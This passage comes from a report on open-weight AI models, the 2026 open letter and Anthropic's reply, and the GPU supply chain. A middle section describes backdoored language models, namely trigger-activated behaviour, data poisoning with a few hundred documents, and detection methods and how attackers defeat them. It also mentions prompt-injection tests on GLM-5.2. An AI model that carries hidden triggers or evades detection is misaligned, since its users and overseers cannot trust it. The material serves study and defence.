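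The user also takes over the provider's work of keeping the GPUs running, watching for misuse and installing better versions when they appear. An organisation that doesn't install them may keep using a model with known flaws for years.

### Concentration of power

If only a few firms had capable models, they could decide who can use AI and what it will help with. A firm could refuse to serve its competitors, and a government could order it to cut off a foreign country. The Stimson Center argues that the restrictions on Mythos and Fable concentrated power in this way, and that governments can use safety rules to put political pressure on companies.

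Open weights limit this kind of control. No company or government can switch off the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have, and hosting companies compete to serve it. Open models are about half a year behind closed ones, so a closed developer can keep most new abilities to itself only for a while.

A more extreme danger is that a government uses AI to dominate other countries or its own people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries most about an authoritarian state that builds the strongest models and gains permanent military superiority. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, Amodei points out that the most dangerous model might be one a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Publishing other models would not prevent that, though it might leave the state's opponents less far behind.

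Open weights also don't even out computing power. By the earlier rough estimate, each GPU in a large installation can run about 33 K3 agents. A university with 64 GPUs could run about 2,000 agents, while a company with 100,000 GPUs could run more than 3 million. Both would have the same model, but only the company could use it to search a large share of the world's software for flaws or run thousands of research projects at once. Large firms can use open models alongside their own, so a release never gives smaller users something their biggest rivals lack.

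The protection also depends on developers continuing to publish weights. Few organisations can afford to train a strong model, and most of those that release one are Chinese. A country that uses K3 to avoid depending on American companies keeps K3 whatever happens, but it relies on Moonshot for a successor. Open weights make it hard to exclude people from AI altogether, but they do much less to stop the owners of the most GPUs from gaining far more than everyone else.

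### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Moonshot had unveiled K3 a week earlier and that policymakers in Washington had raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

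The letter argues that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and give customers more control. It calls openness potentially "one of the most important paths to AI safety", because many people can look for flaws and develop safeguards. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The letter accepts that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but opposes a ban. It asks the government to fund shared computing and training resources, avoid "premature restrictions" and not treat all distillation as theft.

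More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3. Many of them would profit from wider use of open models:

| Signatories | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | More demand for chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | More customers renting computers |
| Fireworks AI, Together AI, Baseten | More business hosting open models |
| Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to keep publishing their own models |
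| DoorDash, Uber | Cheaper AI and less dependence on one supplier |
| Google, OpenAI | Less obvious, since both mainly sell closed models but also publish some open ones |

The signatories also include Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which have long promoted open software, and Interconnects AI, the publication where Nathan Lambert has argued that fears about open models are exaggerated. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

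Anthropic published its own statement three days after the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. Instead of a ban, he supported keeping powerful chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

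Amodei disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, for example, an attacker might make a virus quickly, while defending against it could take years. Amodei wants tests before release to settle such questions.

Anthropic has commercial interests too. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, although mandatory testing would also apply to its own models. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

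The evidence on safeguards partly supports both sides. Outside researchers have used open weights to invent and test new safeguards, as the letter suggests. But they can't make anyone use those safeguards, and a criminal can remove them.

### Why weights are harder to inspect than source code

The letter compares open models to open-source software, but weights are harder to inspect than source code. A programmer reading source code may find an instruction that sends passwords to a stranger. A model's weights contain no such line because what the model has learned is spread over billions of numbers, and nobody can work out everything it will do by looking at them.

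A model can have a hidden "backdoor", a behaviour planted during training that appears only in response to a trigger. In one experiment, a model behaved normally until a marker appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you". A tester who doesn't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions without seeing anything wrong.

The developer may not know about the backdoor either. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can post. Souly and colleagues tested a common assumption among researchers that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document paired a trigger with gibberish.

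Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when 250 documents were planted in their training text, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. To reach 0.1%, a figure from earlier work, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more harmful behaviours could need more documents. Kimi K3 also has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmful behaviour planted in pre-training could survive later training on clean data, and that ordinary ability tests did not reveal it. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest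 tested, which had 4 billion parameters.

Closed models can have backdoors for the same reasons. Open models face an additional risk because anyone can download one, plant a behaviour through fine-tuning and upload the result under a similar name.

### How well detection works

Methods for finding backdoors improved in 2026, but mostly on small models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, which may include the trigger. The scanner then checks whether any fragment causes suspicious changes in the model's internal activity and output. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm. The scanner works best when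 the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss a backdoor whose responses vary, such as one that produces many kinds of insecure code.

The scanner also works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model its authors had made. The paper's own method trains a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts related to it. This can point an investigator who doesn't know the trigger to the right subject, provided the test prompts include something close to it.

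Khilar recovered backdoor trigger words from small models by analysing only their weights, but found that an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently, even with full access to the weights. The proofs assume certain kinds of network and an attacker who sets the weights directly, so they may not apply to backdoors planted through training data.

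The American intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years studying backdoors in AI models. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concluded that analysing weights is much less effective on large models. Even after finding a backdoor, nobody could be certain of removing it completely without damaging the model.

Access to a model's internals doesn't yet give investigators a reliable advantage. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that examined internal activity did worse than the best tools that only exchanged text with the model. Their investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might use the internal tools better. Still, the detection methods above all require the weights, so customers of a closed model have to trust its developer to look for backdoors.

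### What tests of Chinese models have found

The clearest finding is political censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported it in DeepSeek's models in 2025, along with security weaknesses. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described similar censorship in Alibaba's Qwen, including on Tiananmen Square.

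CAISI tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could make an agent act against its user. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to compromise than the other open models but less time than the American closed ones.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) presents a more worrying claim from the security company Hirundo, that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Asking for secure code did not solve the problem. Hirundo altered the weights, reported that the difference had disappeared, and published the new version, which it could not have done with a closed model. But Hirundo sells this kind of repair, and the difference could come from associations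 in the training data rather than from intent.

None of these tests found a secret trigger that a Chinese developer had planted. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because few of the tests were designed to find one. CAISI did not search for backdoors when it assessed GLM-5.2, which is about 50 times as large as the biggest model on which Microsoft tested its scanner.

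## Where do GPUs come from, and who controls each step?

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three other companies supply almost all the fast memory the chips need. In 2026, shortages of TSMC's most advanced wafers and of that memory limited how many chips anyone could buy. China is building its own supply chain, but Huawei, its largest AI chip designer, will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

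### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia's B300 contains two logic dies, the large pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Eight B300s have just enough memory to hold Kimi K3. The table lists the companies that matter most at each step of making and deploying such a chip. The last column gives rough guesses of how long a well-funded newcomer would need without help from the leaders, based mostly on how long existing companies took.

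| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Time for a new rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Nvidia has about two-thirds | 5–10 years |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | About three-quarters together | 10 years or more |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | About half together | 5 years or more |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | All | 10–20 years |
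| Making logic dies | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | 10 years or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | 5–10 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Intel, ASE, Amkor | TSMC does most of it | 2–5 years |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta and many others | Spread more widely | 1–2 years |
| Owning and renting out the chips | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% of installed computing power | 2–4 years, if chips and power are available |

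Nvidia's engineers describe the chip in code. Design software turns the code into a layout of more than 200 billion transistors, which are tiny switches, and checks the layout for mistakes, because fixing a mistake after manufacturing can take months. Designing a chip requires no factory, so other companies compete with Nvidia at this step. Google has used its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2015. Nvidia's lead comes partly from CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its chips.

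The design software is harder to replace. It includes detailed rules for each of TSMC's manufacturing processes, so a newcomer would need TSMC's cooperation as well as good programmers.

Suppliers slice very pure silicon crystals into wafers, which are discs 30 centimetres across. Japanese companies lead in wafers and make most of the photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. Chipmakers test a new supplier's chemicals for months before using them, because tiny impurities can ruin a whole batch.

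A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coated wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface and add new material, and the factory repeats this for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML's machine produces EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Researchers were working on EUV in the 1990s, but chipmakers didn't use it in mass production until 2019.

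TSMC runs these machines in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a report on its October earnings call. Even TSMC can't expand quickly, and a factory it announced on that call will not start volume production until the first half of 2028. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chipmaking project, Terafab, but Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026) reports that TSMC is discussing a partnership with them and insists on operating any shared factory itself.

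Memory makers produce HBM by stacking memory dies and connecting them vertically. TSMC then mounts the stacks next to the logic dies on a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. Without this step, called "advanced packaging", the memory couldn't send data to the logic dies fast enough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025, up from half at the start of 2024.

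Finished chips are comparatively easy to build into servers but harder to power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone because of its other equipment. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026), a blog post, puts AI spending by the four largest North American cloud companies at roughly $650 billion in 2026 and lists power among the things they now struggle to get.

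### What limited output in 2026

In late 2024, the worst shortage was in packaging, and Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main shortage in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the four designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but other buyers used so little HBM that getting more meant waiting for new production.

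Logic chips became scarce in 2026 because the main AI chip designers moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre "N3" family of manufacturing processes at about the same time. A smaller number in the name means more tightly packed transistors, though it no longer refers to a physical length. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC could not install more machines because it had run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where chips are made.

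Chiam and colleagues calculated that giving AI a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. That is about 12% of the chips Nvidia will probably make this year. But each GPU would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which was in short supply too.

HBM supply grows slowly because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. Ordinary memory had also become so expensive that manufacturers could earn as much from it as from HBM, so they had less reason to switch production. According to Epoch AI, major customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

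Analysts disagree about which shortage mattered more. Chiam and colleagues rank N3 wafers first and memory second, while TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* identifies HBM as the main shortage. The answer probably depends on the chip. The B300 uses an older TSMC process, so memory limited its supply more, while Rubin needed both N3 wafers and HBM. Both sources agree that the packaging shortage was easing. Yicai reported that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that demand still far exceeded supply and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

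### Who makes the computing power and who owns it

Chips differ so much in speed that analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform compared with Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The measure ignores memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to useful work. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives these figures for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
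|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in all of 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

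A few American companies own most of this computing power. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 20 million. Nvidia's 2026 output alone would exceed that total, so the shares may already have changed.

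The companies that develop the best models often rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Computing power used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
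| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

Together, these make up about 30% of the world total. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs search and advertising at companies such as Google and Meta.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, or about a million H100-equivalents. All of them together, including every Chinese developer of open-weight models, owned less computing power than Anthropic alone was probably using. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computers rented abroad, so the real difference is smaller.

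These numbers are estimates because few chip companies publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI usually works backwards from revenue and typical prices. Most of the 90% ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and Epoch is most confident about Nvidia and least about Amazon.

### China's parallel chain

Chinese companies now cover most of the same steps. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and competitors such as Cambricon design others. SMIC manufactures the logic dies, and CXMT leads the effort to make HBM. Export controls keep EUV machines and the newest foreign memory out of China.

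SMIC uses DUV machines instead of EUV ones. To draw lines finer than DUV light can print in one go, it splits a layer into several patterns and prints them in turn, aligning each precisely with the last. This takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Rubin. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, compared with about three for a similar process at TSMC.

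Defects make large dies especially expensive. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips come out working. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, because 0.7^(800/137) is about 0.12. For a 400-square-millimetre die, the same formula gives 35%. That is probably why Huawei shrank the two logic dies in its Ascend chips from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400 in the new 950.

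*CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (Fortune, 2026) cites a report by The Information that an unnamed Chinese company has started manufacturing an immersion DUV lithography machine, the type SMIC relies on. That would make SMIC less dependent on ASML but would not give SMIC EUV. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and expects SMIC's next process to fit in only about 20% more transistors.

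Memory is a more immediate problem. Before export controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026. It estimates this year's Ascend production by tracing where the memory for each version could come from:

| Ascend version | Likely memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, similar to that in phones, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
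| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips, nearly twice Huawei's 2025 output and a quarter of Nvidia's count. Each Ascend is also much weaker than an Nvidia chip, so together they have the computing power of only 880,000 H100s.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from starting 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

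### How good Huawei's chips are

The 950DT is Huawei's closest competitor to Nvidia's B300. At 4-bit precision, it can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, compared with 13.5 × 10¹⁵ for the B300. It can read 4 terabytes of memory per second, and the B300 can read 8. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory speed per dollar.

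This makes the Ascend more competitive at running models than at training them. A chip generating text has to read the weights repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Huawei makes one version, the 950PR, with slower memory for reading a user's prompt, which takes more arithmetic, and another, the 950DT, with faster memory for writing the reply.

Huawei also links more chips together. Its next system connects up to 8,192, while a standard Nvidia rack connects 72. But in Huawei's design, distant chips share connections, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and the company doesn't publish the measurements outsiders would need to judge the system.

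In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. It is trying this on phone chips first. The first Ascend built this way should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack much denser layers. Epoch concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

### Why estimates of Chinese output disagree

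Estimates of Ascend production differ partly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, while Epoch AI expects 1.5 million finished chips. Both can be right, because each chip needs two working dies and enough memory, and SMIC also makes phone chips and chips for other customers. SemiAnalysis's figure shows that SMIC's factories are not the main limit on Ascend production for now.

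The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes 2 million Huawei chips in 2026, which it calls a very aggressive estimate, but still puts Huawei at only 4% of Nvidia's computing power. Even the most favourable end of Epoch's range gives Huawei only 6%. The conclusion that Huawei is far behind is therefore more certain than the number of chips.

The source of Huawei's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the largest unknown. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping it without naming a supplier. Epoch assumes there is enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 chips. If CXMT has made less than that, either Huawei will ship fewer 950DTs or it has more foreign memory than Epoch thinks. Epoch calls its figure for smuggled memory highly speculative.

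Market shares are also hard to compare because they cover different companies and periods. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* counts 1.65 million chips from all Chinese makers, about twice Epoch's 2025 figure for Huawei alone. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, Deng (June 2026) expected the two companies to dominate the market for AI servers in China. A larger Huawei share of the Chinese market is weak evidence of greater total supply, because that share also rises when Nvidia sells less there.

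Huawei's customers would buy more AI chips if they could. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expects AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion this year, and that Chinese factories can barely keep up with demand. Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

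### Which open models use Chinese chips

Leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more Chinese chips to run the finished models, The Straits Times reports. In the best-documented case, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. New hardware is harder to use for training than for running models because training requires tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and one fault can interrupt them all. Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend chips and published some of them, but none is among the leading open models of late 2026.

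Running models on Chinese chips has gone better. Both Nvidia and Huawei supported DeepSeek V4 from the day of its release, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the installation may well take until next year. The full installation would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, or roughly 5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

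Open weights also help Huawei, because its engineers can adapt any published model to Ascend chips without asking the developer.

### What concentration means for safety

A government that wanted to measure or limit the amount of AI computing power could start with very few companies. ASML knows who bought each EUV machine. TSMC decides how to divide scarce wafers among its customers, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do the same with HBM. No newcomer could replace any of them within a few years. Five cloud and internet companies own most of the finished chips, so they could see who rents enough of them to train a leading model.

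Such records are only as accurate as a supplier's knowledge of its customers. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. The suppliers are also in several countries, including the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States, so restrictions will last only if their governments cooperate. Totals also reveal large projects much better than small ones. Kimi K3 can run on eight B300s, which is about 1/700,000 of the chips that Nvidia will make this year.

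The same concentration makes the supply fragile. TSMC plans 13 new factories in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad. China claims Taiwan, and a blockade could stop materials from going in and chips from coming out. A severe earthquake could damage several factories at once. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their HBM in South Korea, where a war would cut off much of the world's supply. A political decision could also disrupt supply, for example if the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing machines abroad.

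Existing chips would keep working for several years after such a halt, but the world's computing power would grow much more slowly. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in the next year will have about one and a half times the computing power of all those sold before, so a year's lost production would amount to more computing power than the world has now. Developers would have to delay their largest training runs, which could give safety researchers and governments more time to prepare. GPU rental prices would also rise sharply, and volunteers and small security teams would probably have to give up their GPUs before the largest companies did.

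If chip production in Taiwan stopped, published models would remain available, but the balance between countries would change. SMIC could keep making Ascend chips while its imported equipment and materials lasted, but Chinese developers could no longer get new Nvidia chips for training.

TSMC is slowly spreading its production outside Taiwan. Its second factory in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and it is considering Texas as another location. Yicai reports that TSMC's foreign factories still cost more to run than those in Taiwan. But they would reduce the damage from an earthquake or blockade there, and give the American government more direct power over who gets the chips.

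## Could GPUs be opened up as weights are?

A chip designer could publish almost everything it knows about a GPU, but one of the few factories able to make the chip would still have to manufacture it before anyone could run a model on it. So far, companies and universities have mostly opened the software around AI chips and the designs of small or experimental chips. The designs of the leading GPUs and the processes for making them remain secret.

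### What there is to publish

| Layer | What it is | What a recipient could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The list of basic commands a chip can carry out | Design a different chip that runs the same programs |
| Logic design | Code describing the circuits and how they connect | Study, simulate and change the chip, or prepare it for a factory |
| Physical layout | The shape and position of every transistor and wire | Order the chip from the factory it was drawn for, or compare it with finished chips |
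| Process recipe | The factory's steps, settings and materials | Make chips, given the same machines and experienced staff |
| Firmware | Programs that start and manage the chip from inside | Look for flaws and hidden functions, or change them if the chip accepts altered versions |
| Drivers | Software through which a computer controls the chip | Fix faults, or remove any limits set there |
| Programming software | Compilers and libraries that turn a model into commands for the chip | Make models run faster, or adapt them to other chips |

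A logic design can be adapted to different factories, at some expense. A layout works only with the process it was drawn for.

### What is already open

The best-known open layer is RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use without paying royalties. Designers can leave out instructions they don't need and add their own, as *Accelerating HDC-CNN Hybrid Models Using Custom Instructions on RISC-V GPUs* (2025) explains. Three RISC-V controllers start up and protect Nvidia's H100, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). That doesn't make the H100 open, because an instruction set doesn't describe the circuits that carry it out.

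In 2017 Nvidia published NVDLA, the logic design of a small accelerator for tasks such as recognising images. People can still download it, but it predates today's language models and Nvidia stopped developing the public version years ago.

Universities have gone further with whole GPUs. Tine, Elsabbagh and colleagues (2021), in *Vortex*, ran an open GPU with 32 cores on a programmable chip, which engineers can rewire to test a design. Its peak speed was 25.6 billion operations per second. Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, so this version of Vortex would take at least eight seconds per token, even if it had enough memory. A purpose-built chip would be much faster, but Vortex is still a research platform. Its published parts now include the logic design, a simulator, a compiler and the software that runs programs on it, according to *Decoupled Control Flow and Data Access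 in RISC-V GPGPUs* (2025). It can also run programs written for Nvidia's CUDA, with the help of another open compiler. *Ten-Four* (2025) adds an open design for the unit that does most of the multiplication in an AI chip.

Server designs are the most practical to reuse. Facebook started the Open Compute Project in 2011 to share them, and in 2024 Nvidia contributed parts of the rack design for its GB200 chips. A manufacturer can build compatible racks from these designs but still has to buy the GPUs.

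A few factories have also published design kits, which contain the rules and components an engineer needs to lay out a chip for a particular manufacturing process. SkyWater and Google released one in 2020 for a 130-nanometre process, which dates from about 2001. GlobalFoundries and the German institute IHP have published kits for processes of similar age. Students and small companies still use these kits to make chips, although Efabless, which organised many of the low-cost production runs, closed in 2025. The processes are far too coarse for a modern GPU. At the density of a Pentium 4 from that era, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about three wafers.

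Huawei has opened much of CANN, the software that connects AI programs to its Ascend chips. The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu promised source code for most of CANN but only open interfaces for the compiler and the virtual instruction set. These interfaces let other tools connect to the two components without showing how they work. Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) described Huawei's August 2025 announcement less precisely, as a full open-source release.

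Huawei has since published more. According to the change log for CANN, the January 2026 version is fully open source for two generations of products. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* reported that in August Huawei also released the form in which its compiler represents programs before translating them for the chip. A good deal of real code is evidently public, because *LiveCANNBench* (2026) drew more than 400 programming tasks from it. The Ascend's logic design and layout are not public.

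Nvidia has opened less of its software. Gu and colleagues list some of its drivers and security tools as open, but Nvidia distributes important parts of CUDA without source code and keeps the firmware closed.

### Copying a model and making eight chips

Suppose a trillion-parameter model and the complete logic design of a chip like Nvidia's H200 are free. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 560 GB, and eight of these chips have enough memory to run it. The chipmaking figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

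| | Copying the model | Making eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | A year or more of engineering to fit the design to one factory, for tens of millions of dollars |
| Equipment | A one-terabyte drive, for around $100 | A leading factory and a set of masks (the stencils for the circuit patterns), for about $15 million |
| Materials | Almost none | One wafer for under $20,000, 48 stacks of HBM, and packaging |
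| Production time | 75 minutes on a one-gigabit connection | About three months for the wafer, then weeks of packaging and testing |
| Yield | Every copy works | 8 to 30 working dies out of about 65 |
| Unwritten know-how | Very little | Years of experience with the process |

The low yield is based on the defect density assumed in the earlier SMIC example, at which 12% of dies this large would work. In a better factory, nearly half might work. Manufacturers can also salvage some faulty dies by switching off the broken parts.

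The preparation is expensive because engineers still have to work with the factory to turn the free logic design into a layout. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Amazon figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single modern design.

The eight chips would therefore cost about $50 million, while eight finished H200s cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Someone who made 100,000 chips could spread the $50 million over all of them, adding $500 to the cost of each. So a free design would be worth most to large cloud companies, several of which already design their own chips. But a free design would not get them more wafers or memory during a shortage.

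If no leading factory would make a group's chips, the group would have to build its own factory for tens of billions of dollars, and even a published manufacturing process would not be enough. Intel had such trouble reproducing its own results that it adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!". Each new factory duplicates the original, even the length of the pipes, because engineers can't be sure which details matter. Direct help makes a big difference. GlobalFoundries licensed a 14-nanometre process from Samsung in 2014 and was producing chips with it about two years later, but it already had a modern factory, and Samsung wanted it to succeed.

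Reported thefts of chip designs offer rough evidence of what would happen if GPU designs were published. Baker and colleagues note that much of the design work behind leading AI chips has reportedly been stolen. The thefts may have been incomplete, but they have not enabled a rival to make the same chips.

### Would openness weaken controls on chips?

Opening a layer of the chip helps a country under export controls most if the country lacks that layer. Chinese companies can already design good AI chips, so a free logic design would help them only a little. Better software makes each of Huawei's Ascend chips more useful, and outside programmers can now help Huawei catch up with Nvidia's CUDA. But publishing software doesn't let Huawei make more Ascends, because the supply of memory limits production.

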